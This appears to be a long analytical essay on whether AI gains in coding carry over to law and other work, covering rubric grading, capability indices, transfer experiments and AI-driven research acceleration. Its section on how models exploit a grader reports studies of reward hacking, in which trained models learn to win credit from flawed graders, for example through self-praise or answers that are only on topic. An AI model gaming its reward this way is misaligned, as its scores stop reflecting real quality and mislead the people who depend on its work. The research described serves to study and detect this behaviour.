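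GPT-4o-mini graded answers both during training and in the main evaluation, so some of the gain could come from the model learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, whether or not they are better. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because rubric training in science also raised scores on a multiple-choice test with fixed answers, by up to 7% in relative terms.

In law, *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On et al., 2025) draws its rubrics from existing court judgments, which requires no new expert work. A model extracted the issues the parties raised, and the court's conclusion on each, from 24,406 judgments of Korean district courts. A model being tested predicts the outcome of a case and earns up to ten points: five for the right final order, two for raising the issues the court dealt with, and three for deciding them as the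 court did. Two groups of licensed lawyers applying the rubrics separately agreed closely, with a coefficient of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. The better model graders reached 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers. They erred towards leniency, often accepting a legal concept merely similar to the right one.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues tested twelve models on these cases, and the best, GPT-4.1, scored 5.71 out of ten. Reinforcement learning with the rubrics made a model's conclusions on the issues more accurate, but the model also raised fewer of the issues that the court had considered, so it could miss an argument that matters to a client. The researchers kept only cases where the law fixes the outcome. Kahn's objection is strongest in the cases they left out, where the judge has discretion, such as over the length of a prison sentence.

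Other researchers are trying to extend the method. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, turn a small amount of expert judgment into an automatic reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that builds its rubrics from material on the web. It also covers mathematics rubrics that lower the score for faulty reasoning when the final answer happens to be right, so the method is useful even where automatic checks exist.

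### How models exploit a grader

Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including answers that score well for bad reasons. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) produced it on purpose. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a rubric grader and planted one known flaw in the grader at a time. In one run, the grader gave a bonus to any answer that praised itself.

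In six of eight combinations of flaw and training set, the model found and exploited the flaw. The score it was training on kept rising while the score from the clean grader stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean grader, and 36.1 after training with the grader that favoured self-praise. In the other two combinations, the model didn't find the flaw, probably because it so rarely wrote the kind of thing that earned the bonus.

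Those flaws were artificial. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, looked for natural ones in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with a much stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers took the rubric items for which the model had newly earned credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

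With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions during training, so by the end most of what the model was learning to get credit for was wrong. Its HealthBench score peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of the gain. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Typical errors were giving full credit when an answer met one half of a two-part item, reading in a claim that the answer never made, and accepting an answer that was merely on the right topic. Gunjal and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini as their grader the year before, so their figures deserve some caution.

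Training with a stronger grader still left problems. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model trained this way with the original, untrained one. When the three judges had the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding answers for including something, and very little to penalising them for being wrong or irrelevant. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A model trained this way to write legal briefs might mention every clause in a contract without making clear which one matters most to the case.

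These experiments used small models, and the largest AI companies don't publish how they train theirs. Bigger models may be better at finding flaws, but Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern with the weak grader in models of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. Remedies are appearing quickly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some rubric items at random at every step, so that the model doesn't keep training on the same checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

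Graders also improve as models do. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, tested how often models pick the better of two answers to questions of Chinese law. GPT-4o was right 74.6% of the time and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 86.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. For drafting documents such as indictments, the scores were 68.6% and 82.7%. Two people who independently judged a sample of the pairs agreed about 80% of the time, so the best model is roughly as consistent as a human reader. But Huang and colleagues chose pairs with a clear difference in quality and dropped those on which the human check disagreed with the automatic one. Sixteen drafts by the same model are likely to be much closer in quality, so grading them during training would be harder.

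### Why more graders may not help

Taking a majority vote among several unreliable graders can improve accuracy, but only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose three graders are each right 66% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right (0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66, or about 0.29) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.44), for a total of about 73%. Nine such graders would reach about 84%. But if the three graders always make the same mistakes, their vote is right 66% of the time, the same as a single grader.

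Models' errors overlap more than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time, and the majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time. If the models had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which by a standard formula makes the nine models equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more equally correlated models could never raise that figure above 2.6. People themselves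 disagree on many of the questions, so the gap between the majority's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected under independence would probably be narrower on clearer material. It fell from 22 points to about 8 on an easier set, where the majority was right 88.7% of the time.

Errors that graders share also do the most damage in training. Random mistakes favour different attempts each time, so they cancel out over thousands of attempts. A shared mistake rewards the same behaviour every time, so training strengthens that behaviour, and adding similar models to the panel does not correct the mistake. Different kinds of checks are more likely to catch it. A program that looks up every cited case in a court database gives no extra marks for confident prose, and a lawyer who read one draft in a hundred would soon notice that the briefs had tripled in length.

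## Whether one general ability underlies the gains

Another test of premise 2 is statistical. If the method behind AI coding is general, models that are better at coding should also be better at mathematics, science and the other skills that benchmarks measure. On the whole they are. One possible explanation is that a single ability underlies all these tasks, in which case progress in coding is itself a reason to expect progress in law. Another is that AI companies have simply worked on everything at once. Progress in coding would then give little reason to expect progress in law without separate work on law.

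### One scale for every model

The best-known measure of general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates from 41 benchmarks. A plain average of scores wouldn't work because developers test their models on different benchmarks, and each benchmark is informative only for a while. Models much too weak for a benchmark score about 0%, and models much too strong for it score about 100%.

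The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point.

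On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (high reasoning) has 2.65. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 2. GPT-4 should then score σ(−0.8), or 31%, and GPT-5 σ(1.3), or 79%. If the difficulty is 3.5, they should score 2% and 15%. GPT-4's score is then so close to zero that the benchmark barely separates it from a model with half its capability.

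Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a program starts with a guess for each and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the program can compare two models that were never tested on the same one.

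Epoch AI scales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI warns that a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders.

The index assumes a single ability, so a high score can't show that one exists. The evidence is how well one number per model reproduces the benchmark scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average, although Ho and colleagues had fitted it to those same results.

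Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two from different categories. So a ranking in one category, such as coding, typically predicts a ranking in another, such as mathematics, nearly as well as it predicts another ranking in its own category.

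A third approach, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats this for the variation that remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. This is what people mean when they say that a general factor dominates AI benchmarks.

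### What one number leaves out

Most of the other components were no larger than random numbers would produce. The second was borderline. It gives positive weight to benchmarks in which a model carries out a long task by itself, such as operating a desktop computer, working in a simulated company or building a factory in the game Factorio. It gives negative weight to questions about videos, a test of visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

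The analyst at Epoch AI interpreted the component as being good at acting as an agent and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. The name "Claudiness" comes from the scores: the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Claudiness is about working as an agent, of which coding is one case. People sometimes describe it as skill at coding, but the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified isn't weighted heavily in it.

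Epoch has since published separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general one. A model with a mathematics index of 170 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model whose general index is 170. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had a software index above their general one. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics indices of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general indices.

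OpenAI's recent models, by contrast, are stronger in mathematics than in software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has a general index of 166, with a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower general index, 164, but scores 167 in software. Both companies have since released stronger models, which Hong (2026) places at the top of the general index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* OpenAI's relative weakness in software seems to have persisted, since Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx, a benchmark of commercially valuable work, despite being weak at software engineering.

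The size of these gaps matters more than their direction. The record rose 12.5 points in the ten months to June 2026, or about 1.25 points a month. At that rate, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software scores equals roughly five months of progress. Epoch's margin of error for a leading model is about three points either way, and a domain index uses fewer benchmarks, so no single gap is certain. But a leading model's weaker domains seem to lag its stronger ones by months, not years.

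A single scale of ability works only for comparing AI models with each other. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Many models do the opposite, and a single scale can't place a model both above and below the same person. In 2026 an extended version of the index therefore rated people and models on four abilities instead of one. These correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests.

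In the four-ability version, the leading models are above every group of human experts in scientific knowledge and below them on abstract puzzles. As agents, they had just about reached the level of a skilled generalist by late August 2026. The four abilities are less firmly established than the single one. Scores exist for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs agreed on the same four abilities only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new release of a model tends to improve on the last.

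### Whether time alone produces the correlation

The main objection to all these correlations is that models released years apart differ in everything. An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose eight models, four released in 2024 and four in 2026, took one test of coding and one of contract drafting:

| Model | Year | Coding | Contract drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 25 | 15 |
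| B | 2024 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 2024 | 35 | 15 |
| D | 2024 | 35 | 25 |
| E | 2026 | 65 | 55 |
| F | 2026 | 65 | 65 |
| G | 2026 | 75 | 55 |
| H | 2026 | 75 | 65 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between coding and contract drafting is 0.94, but within either year it is exactly zero. In 2026, for instance, the two models that are better at coding and the two that are worse both average 60 on contracts. Separate efforts to improve each skill could have produced this table without any gain in a general ability.

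Epoch AI acknowledges the problem in its own data. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the complexity scientist David Krakauer (2026) tested how much of the general factor remains after removing the trend over time. He used 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variation. He then estimated how much each benchmark's scores rise with release date, and kept only how far each model was above or below that trend. In the invented table, this would reduce the correlation to zero. In the real data, the first component still explained 77% of the variation, and all ten correlations between pairs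 of benchmarks stayed positive.

He also compared models released around the same time. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. In people, the first component usually explains 40% to 60% of the variation across a range of mental tests. Differences in release date therefore make the general factor larger but don't fully explain it, since models of the same age that are better at coding also tend to be better at science.

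Krakauer also concludes that the factor has been weakening since early 2024 because companies have begun to specialise. The evidence for that is thin, since each period has only seven models, and his data stop in 2025.

His claim that models gain knowledge at the expense of code deserves more suspicion. After removing the general factor, he found mostly negative correlations between the benchmarks, averaging −0.24, and read them as trade-offs. But arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same number. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The adjusted scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. If the five adjusted scores vary equally, their average correlation is −1/4 whatever the models are like. The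 pattern among the pairs may still mean something. For instance, competition mathematics and graduate science went together, as did school arithmetic and coding.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to individual questions from a much larger sample, more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. Many of these are modified copies of a few original models, so the effective sample is smaller. The paper compared six descriptions of how the benchmarks relate to one another. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The general factor rose very consistently with model size, but the gains a larger model makes on one benchmark can go with losses on another.

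These results suggest that AI companies can improve all abilities together by building bigger models. But the automation of coding also came partly from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and a correlation across finished models can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of size.

### One ability or many separate efforts

A general factor can also exist without any general ability. Psychologists have argued about this since Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman attributed this to a single general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and any two tests happened to share some of them.

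Epoch AI describes two possible worlds for AI. In a "deep" world, there is one general ability, and companies can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but companies work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch regards companies' spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, since they would have little reason to hire lawyers and accountants through firms such as Mercor if skill at coding spread to those fields by itself. Even this isn't conclusive, because skill at coding might spread a great deal and companies might still buy expert data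 to avoid falling behind their competitors while they waited to find out.

In the contingent world, the extrapolation could still hold, but it would be expensive, because "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Models could keep improving at everything as long as revenue and investment cover the cost. Small fields would probably come last, and a fall in investment would slow progress in every field.

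### Training on one task and testing on another

Experiments can test whether one general ability underlies the gains better than league tables can. Researchers train a copy of a model on a single kind of task and test it on other kinds. Any improvement on those other kinds is transfer, because the training caused it. Most recent experiments train on mathematics, which, like code, has answers that a program can check. The choice of mathematics may be partly for convenience. In *GlyphBench* (2026), a small model trained on mathematics improved quickly and then levelled off, while the same model trained on 100 programming problems learned more slowly and erratically.

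Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found a large transfer and also a clear limit to it. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had learned from text but had had no further training. One copy practised on 5,000 mathematics problems, and a program checked its final answers. Another copy practised on 5,000 open-ended conversation requests, and a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored its replies. The scores below are percentages:

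| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, though the problems contained almost no programming. It didn't change the science score. It helped considerably with open-ended requests, but the score remained about 15 points below what conversation training achieved. More data of the same kind didn't close the gap, as a version of the model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, reached 65.0.

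The last column counts against the view that ability spreads outward from fields with checkable answers. Training on conversation, which has no right answers, improved mathematics and programming about as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems. In this experiment, skill spread more readily from open-ended tasks to checkable ones than the other way. An AI judge scored the open-ended answers and may share some preferences with the reward model, but the gap in scores remained after Yin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting.

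The model also may not have learned much programming. Training on 1,000 problems was enough to produce most of the gain on checkable tasks, and every form of reinforcement learning that Yin and colleagues tried produced a similar gain. A model that has read a lot of code but never practised solving problems probably has abilities that almost any practice will bring out. This kind of transfer should shrink once a model has had plenty of practice, as the leading models have.

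Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), small models trained only on mathematics kept or slightly improved their scores on general reasoning and programming. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate worked solutions. The model trained with reinforcement learning lost less of its skill in other areas, but its gains outside mathematics were limited.

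The result also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. When the researchers added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, it improved at coding but still not at every task.

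They explain this by separating the choice of an approach from its execution. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to choose the approaches that worked in training. Across 240 questions, the untrained Qwen used an average of 3.24 different approaches per question, and the trained one used 2.66 in the same number of attempts. About one trained answer in eight used an approach that hadn't appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts, although more attempts might have produced it. The narrower range is a disadvantage over many attempts. On most of the mathematics tests, the trained model was right more often on its first try but solved fewer problems than the untrained one when each had 1,024 tries per problem.

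A hypothetical example shows how the same training can help with one task and harm another. Suppose that, on an unfamiliar question, an untrained model calculates step by step 40% of the time, goes through every case 30% of the time, recalls a similar example 20% of the time and looks for an exception to the rule 10% of the time. Training on mathematics then rewards the first two approaches. In the extreme version of Cheng and colleagues' theory, the other two disappear and the first two keep their relative shares, so the model now calculates 57% of the time (0.4 / 0.7). If the question calls for calculation, the chance of choosing the right approach has risen from 40% to 57%. If either recalling a similar example or looking for an exception would work, that chance has fallen from 30% to zero.

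Real training is milder than this, and the models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the ones that write Anthropic's code. But the theory does suggest which work should benefit when a model practises coding. Reconciling accounts rewards much the same habits as debugging, such as breaking the problem up, testing each part and finding the one that fails. A lawyer who argues that a precedent shouldn't apply to her client is looking for an exception, and practice at debugging might make a model less likely to look for one.

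## How skill at coding could carry over to other work

Skill at coding can also help in other fields without improving a model's other skills, such as legal judgement, which practice at debugging may do little for. An agent can do the work by writing a program, as Cherny's prototype did when he asked what music was playing. Coding agents can also speed up AI research, so better models arrive sooner for every field. Premise 3 depends heavily on agents that work by writing programs, and premise 4 on faster AI research.

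### Doing other work by writing programs

Much professional software accepts written commands as well as mouse clicks. Statisticians have long worked in programming languages such as R. Programs for 3D modelling, engineering drawing (CAD) and video editing often have a scripting interface, which lets a script do what a user would do through the menus. An agent that writes good scripts can operate these programs without experience in those fields.

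In *Engines & kernels, not applications*, Davis Treybig describes most design and engineering programs as a powerful engine with a user interface on top. After Effects is an engine for motion graphics, SolidWorks for solid shapes and Ansys for physical simulation. He attributes 90% to 99% of these products' value to the engine, and thinks people have put up with awkward interfaces because they had no other way to use it. A coding agent can instead turn a request in plain English into a series of engine commands, so he expects these programs to become infrastructure that agents use.

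Treybig thinks this is sometimes already better than using the program directly. An agent can carry out repetitive procedures that would take a person a very long time, and it can find functions that experienced users don't know about. He says that even hardware engineers with 10 to 20 years of experience often don't feel expert in CAD simulation. He is an investor looking for start-ups that build on this idea, so he has a stake in it.

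Suppose an online shop wants a picture of a new mug before the factory has made one. A coding agent writes a script for Blender, a free 3D program that accepts commands in Python. The script creates a cylinder 8 cm across and 10 cm tall, opens the top and makes the wall 4 mm thick. It then adds a ring for the handle, applies a blue glaze, places a camera and two lights, and renders the picture. If the agent has misspelled a command, Blender stops with an error message, and the agent corrects the line as it would in any other program.

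The corrected script runs without errors, but the picture is wrong. The agent centred a ring with a radius of 3 cm on the mug's wall, so half of the handle is inside the mug, where the coffee should go. Blender gives no warning, because a ring that passes through a cylinder is a valid shape. The agent can find the fault by looking at the picture or by arithmetic. The inner surface of the wall is 3.6 cm from the centre of the mug, so any part of the handle closer than that is in the wrong place. The agent adds a command to cut this part away, then renders the mug again.

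The shop then asks for a thicker handle. The agent changes one number in the script, and everything else stays the same. By adding a few more lines to the script, the agent can make pictures of the mug in 20 colours.

The agent still has to judge the result. It could check the handle's position by calculation, but it can't calculate whether the mug looks like one people would want to buy. For that, it depends on its own ability to look at a picture, or on someone at the shop.

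The task also has to be one that commands can express. A sculptor modeling a face in Blender pushes the surface around with a virtual brush and adjusts each stroke to what she sees. A script could move the same points, but the agent would have to work out where thousands of them should go. Treybig concedes that existing programs' scripting interfaces are limited, and that one designed for agents would almost certainly look different. Where a program has no suitable command, the agent has to click through the menus as a person would, which is a different skill from writing code.

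Some decisions depend on facts that aren't in the code or data. An agent can write a script that analyses a medical trial in seconds. But if three patients have implausible weights, the decision to leave them out depends on whether a nurse misread the scales, and the agent can't find that out from the spreadsheet.

Anthropic's data on its own users suggest that coding has become accessible to people who aren't programmers. The company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, meaning they got what they set out to get. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

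Success at a coding task is a lower standard than finishing a job for a client. Clark reports in *Import AI 464* that the best AI system successfully completed 2.5% of a set of online freelance projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. Many of the projects were in fields with scriptable software, such as 3D modelling, architecture and animation. The improvement was rapid, but the ability to write scripts was evidently not enough for agents to complete most of the projects.

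### When the process matters as much as the product

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, made a different objection in June 2026. He called coding tools "software-brained" because they prioritize the final product, while in much other work the process matters as much. His objection also applies to tools for non-programmers, since companies have built some of them on the coding tools. One is Anthropic's Cowork, in which the user sets a task and Claude makes a plan and works through it. In an announcement quoted by benn in *Why Cowork can't work*, Anthropic wrote that Cowork is built on "the very same foundations" as its coding tool, Claude Code.

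When a charity's directors spend two months arguing over a five-year plan, they find out which programmes each of them would give up, and they are more likely to carry out a plan they fought for. An agent could write a good plan overnight, and it might be better written than theirs but still worth less to the charity. Similarly, a junior auditor learns what a false invoice looks like by comparing hundreds of invoices with delivery notes, and she won't learn this from an agent's summary.

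The objection is weak where the customer wants only the result, since the shop doesn't care how the picture of the mug was made. The process matters in software too, because programmers who write a payment system learn how it can fail. Ewerlöf fears the loss of that understanding, but AI companies automated the writing of code anyway. Other employers may do the same with plans and audits, and discover later what understanding they have lost.

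Mollick's point gives little reason to predict that automation will stop, but more reason to doubt that AI will match experts at everything. If part of an expert's job is getting ten people to agree, an agent that delivers a finished file hasn't done that job. An agent could interview each director, list their disagreements and bring the directors back together to discuss them, but its makers would have to design it to do that.

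### Estimates of AI's share in AI research

If coding agents speed up AI research enough, other fields may not need scripting interfaces or their own training data to be automated. Before there was much data, experts disagreed about how much AI would speed up AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes some observers who expected full automation of AI research and rapid acceleration, and others who saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

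Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and agents are already good at much of this. Latent.Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on practical tasks. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model could help choose and train models, label data, read logs and direct other agents, at less than $6 an hour for a single agent.

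Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published something about the effect inside their own laboratories. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the measure in September, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how it works. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff do these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI does.

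The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

A share of this kind can rise much faster than the ability behind it. If Claude went from doing not quite most of a task to doing most of it, the task would move from "collaborates" to "leads", so a small improvement across many similar tasks would produce a large jump in the share. Claude also rated its own company's use of Claude, and it might have been too generous. But neither problem makes it likely that the true rise was small, because something had to move a quarter of the work into "leads" in six months.

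In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

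Those numbers measure how long agents run, so an agent that spends all night repeating a failed experiment counts as much as one that succeeds. OpenAI itself warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these numbers. Its figures on finished tasks are more useful. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once.

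Google, by contrast, found no significant acceleration overall. According to Decrypt, the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Kavukcuoglu's remark a month later that AI was a major factor in recent gains seems to conflict with this. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was explaining both the release of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November and the quality of those models. A lab can release variants of a model faster without improving its best model faster, so both accounts may be partly right.

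### An outside estimate of the speed-up

The most careful public estimate of the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

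Much of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The last year therefore brought roughly two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the 1.9 figure fell to 1.4. The difference may arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

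Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers. Its public statements had also been more cautious than its private ones. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August report described a significant speed-up that had not yet reached twofold, while the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

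Even a doubling is much smaller than the 45-fold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic reported for the third quarter.

### What holds research back

Limited computing power is one reason for the difference. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for ten experiments a week, and one idea in twenty works, so it finds an improvement every two weeks on average. If agents write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, the laboratory can still run only ten a week, so it finds improvements no faster. To speed up, it needs more chips, better ideas or experiments that use less computing power.

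An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers have more experiments to run than their chips can handle. In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, the company's most advanced model, and within a week the number of graphics processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

Agents can ease the shortage of computing power by making programs run faster. Clark reports that Anthropic's Fable wrote a GPU kernel, a program that runs directly on a graphics processor, which was 18.7 times as fast as the benchmark's reference version. The next best attempt he lists was 14.4 times as fast. If a laboratory could make all its experiments about 30% faster, which is Fable's lead over that attempt, it could run thirteen in the time it now takes to run ten. Large laboratories would probably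 gain less, because they have already optimised their most important programs.

Some experiments also take a long time whatever the budget. A large training run takes weeks, and researchers may not know whether an idea works at full scale until they try it. If the design of the next run depends on the result, faster coding shortens only the preparation.

People who agree that AI makes researchers more productive can therefore disagree widely about how much it speeds up progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to Anthropic's statement that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. If staff were four times as productive, that would mean 40 times. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, thinks that making research labour about five times as fast would be enough. A simple formula shows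 how much the choice matters:

speed-up of progress = (speed-up of labour)^a

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much labour matters compared with everything else, such as chips. It is about 0.43 if doubling the speed of progress takes a fivefold speed-up of labour, and about 0.19 if it takes a 40-fold speed-up. If staff really worked four times as fast, progress would be 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess for *a* (0.43) and 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's (0.19). Nobody has measured *a* directly, and it probably falls as labour becomes abundant and chips do not.

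When chips are scarce, the choice of experiments matters most. At the imaginary laboratory, a researcher whose ideas work one time in ten instead of one in twenty would double the rate of progress without extra chips. When OpenAI sorted the text its agents produce by type of research work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. People there still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

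Models are improving at such choices. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step in someone else's project is easier than designing a project.

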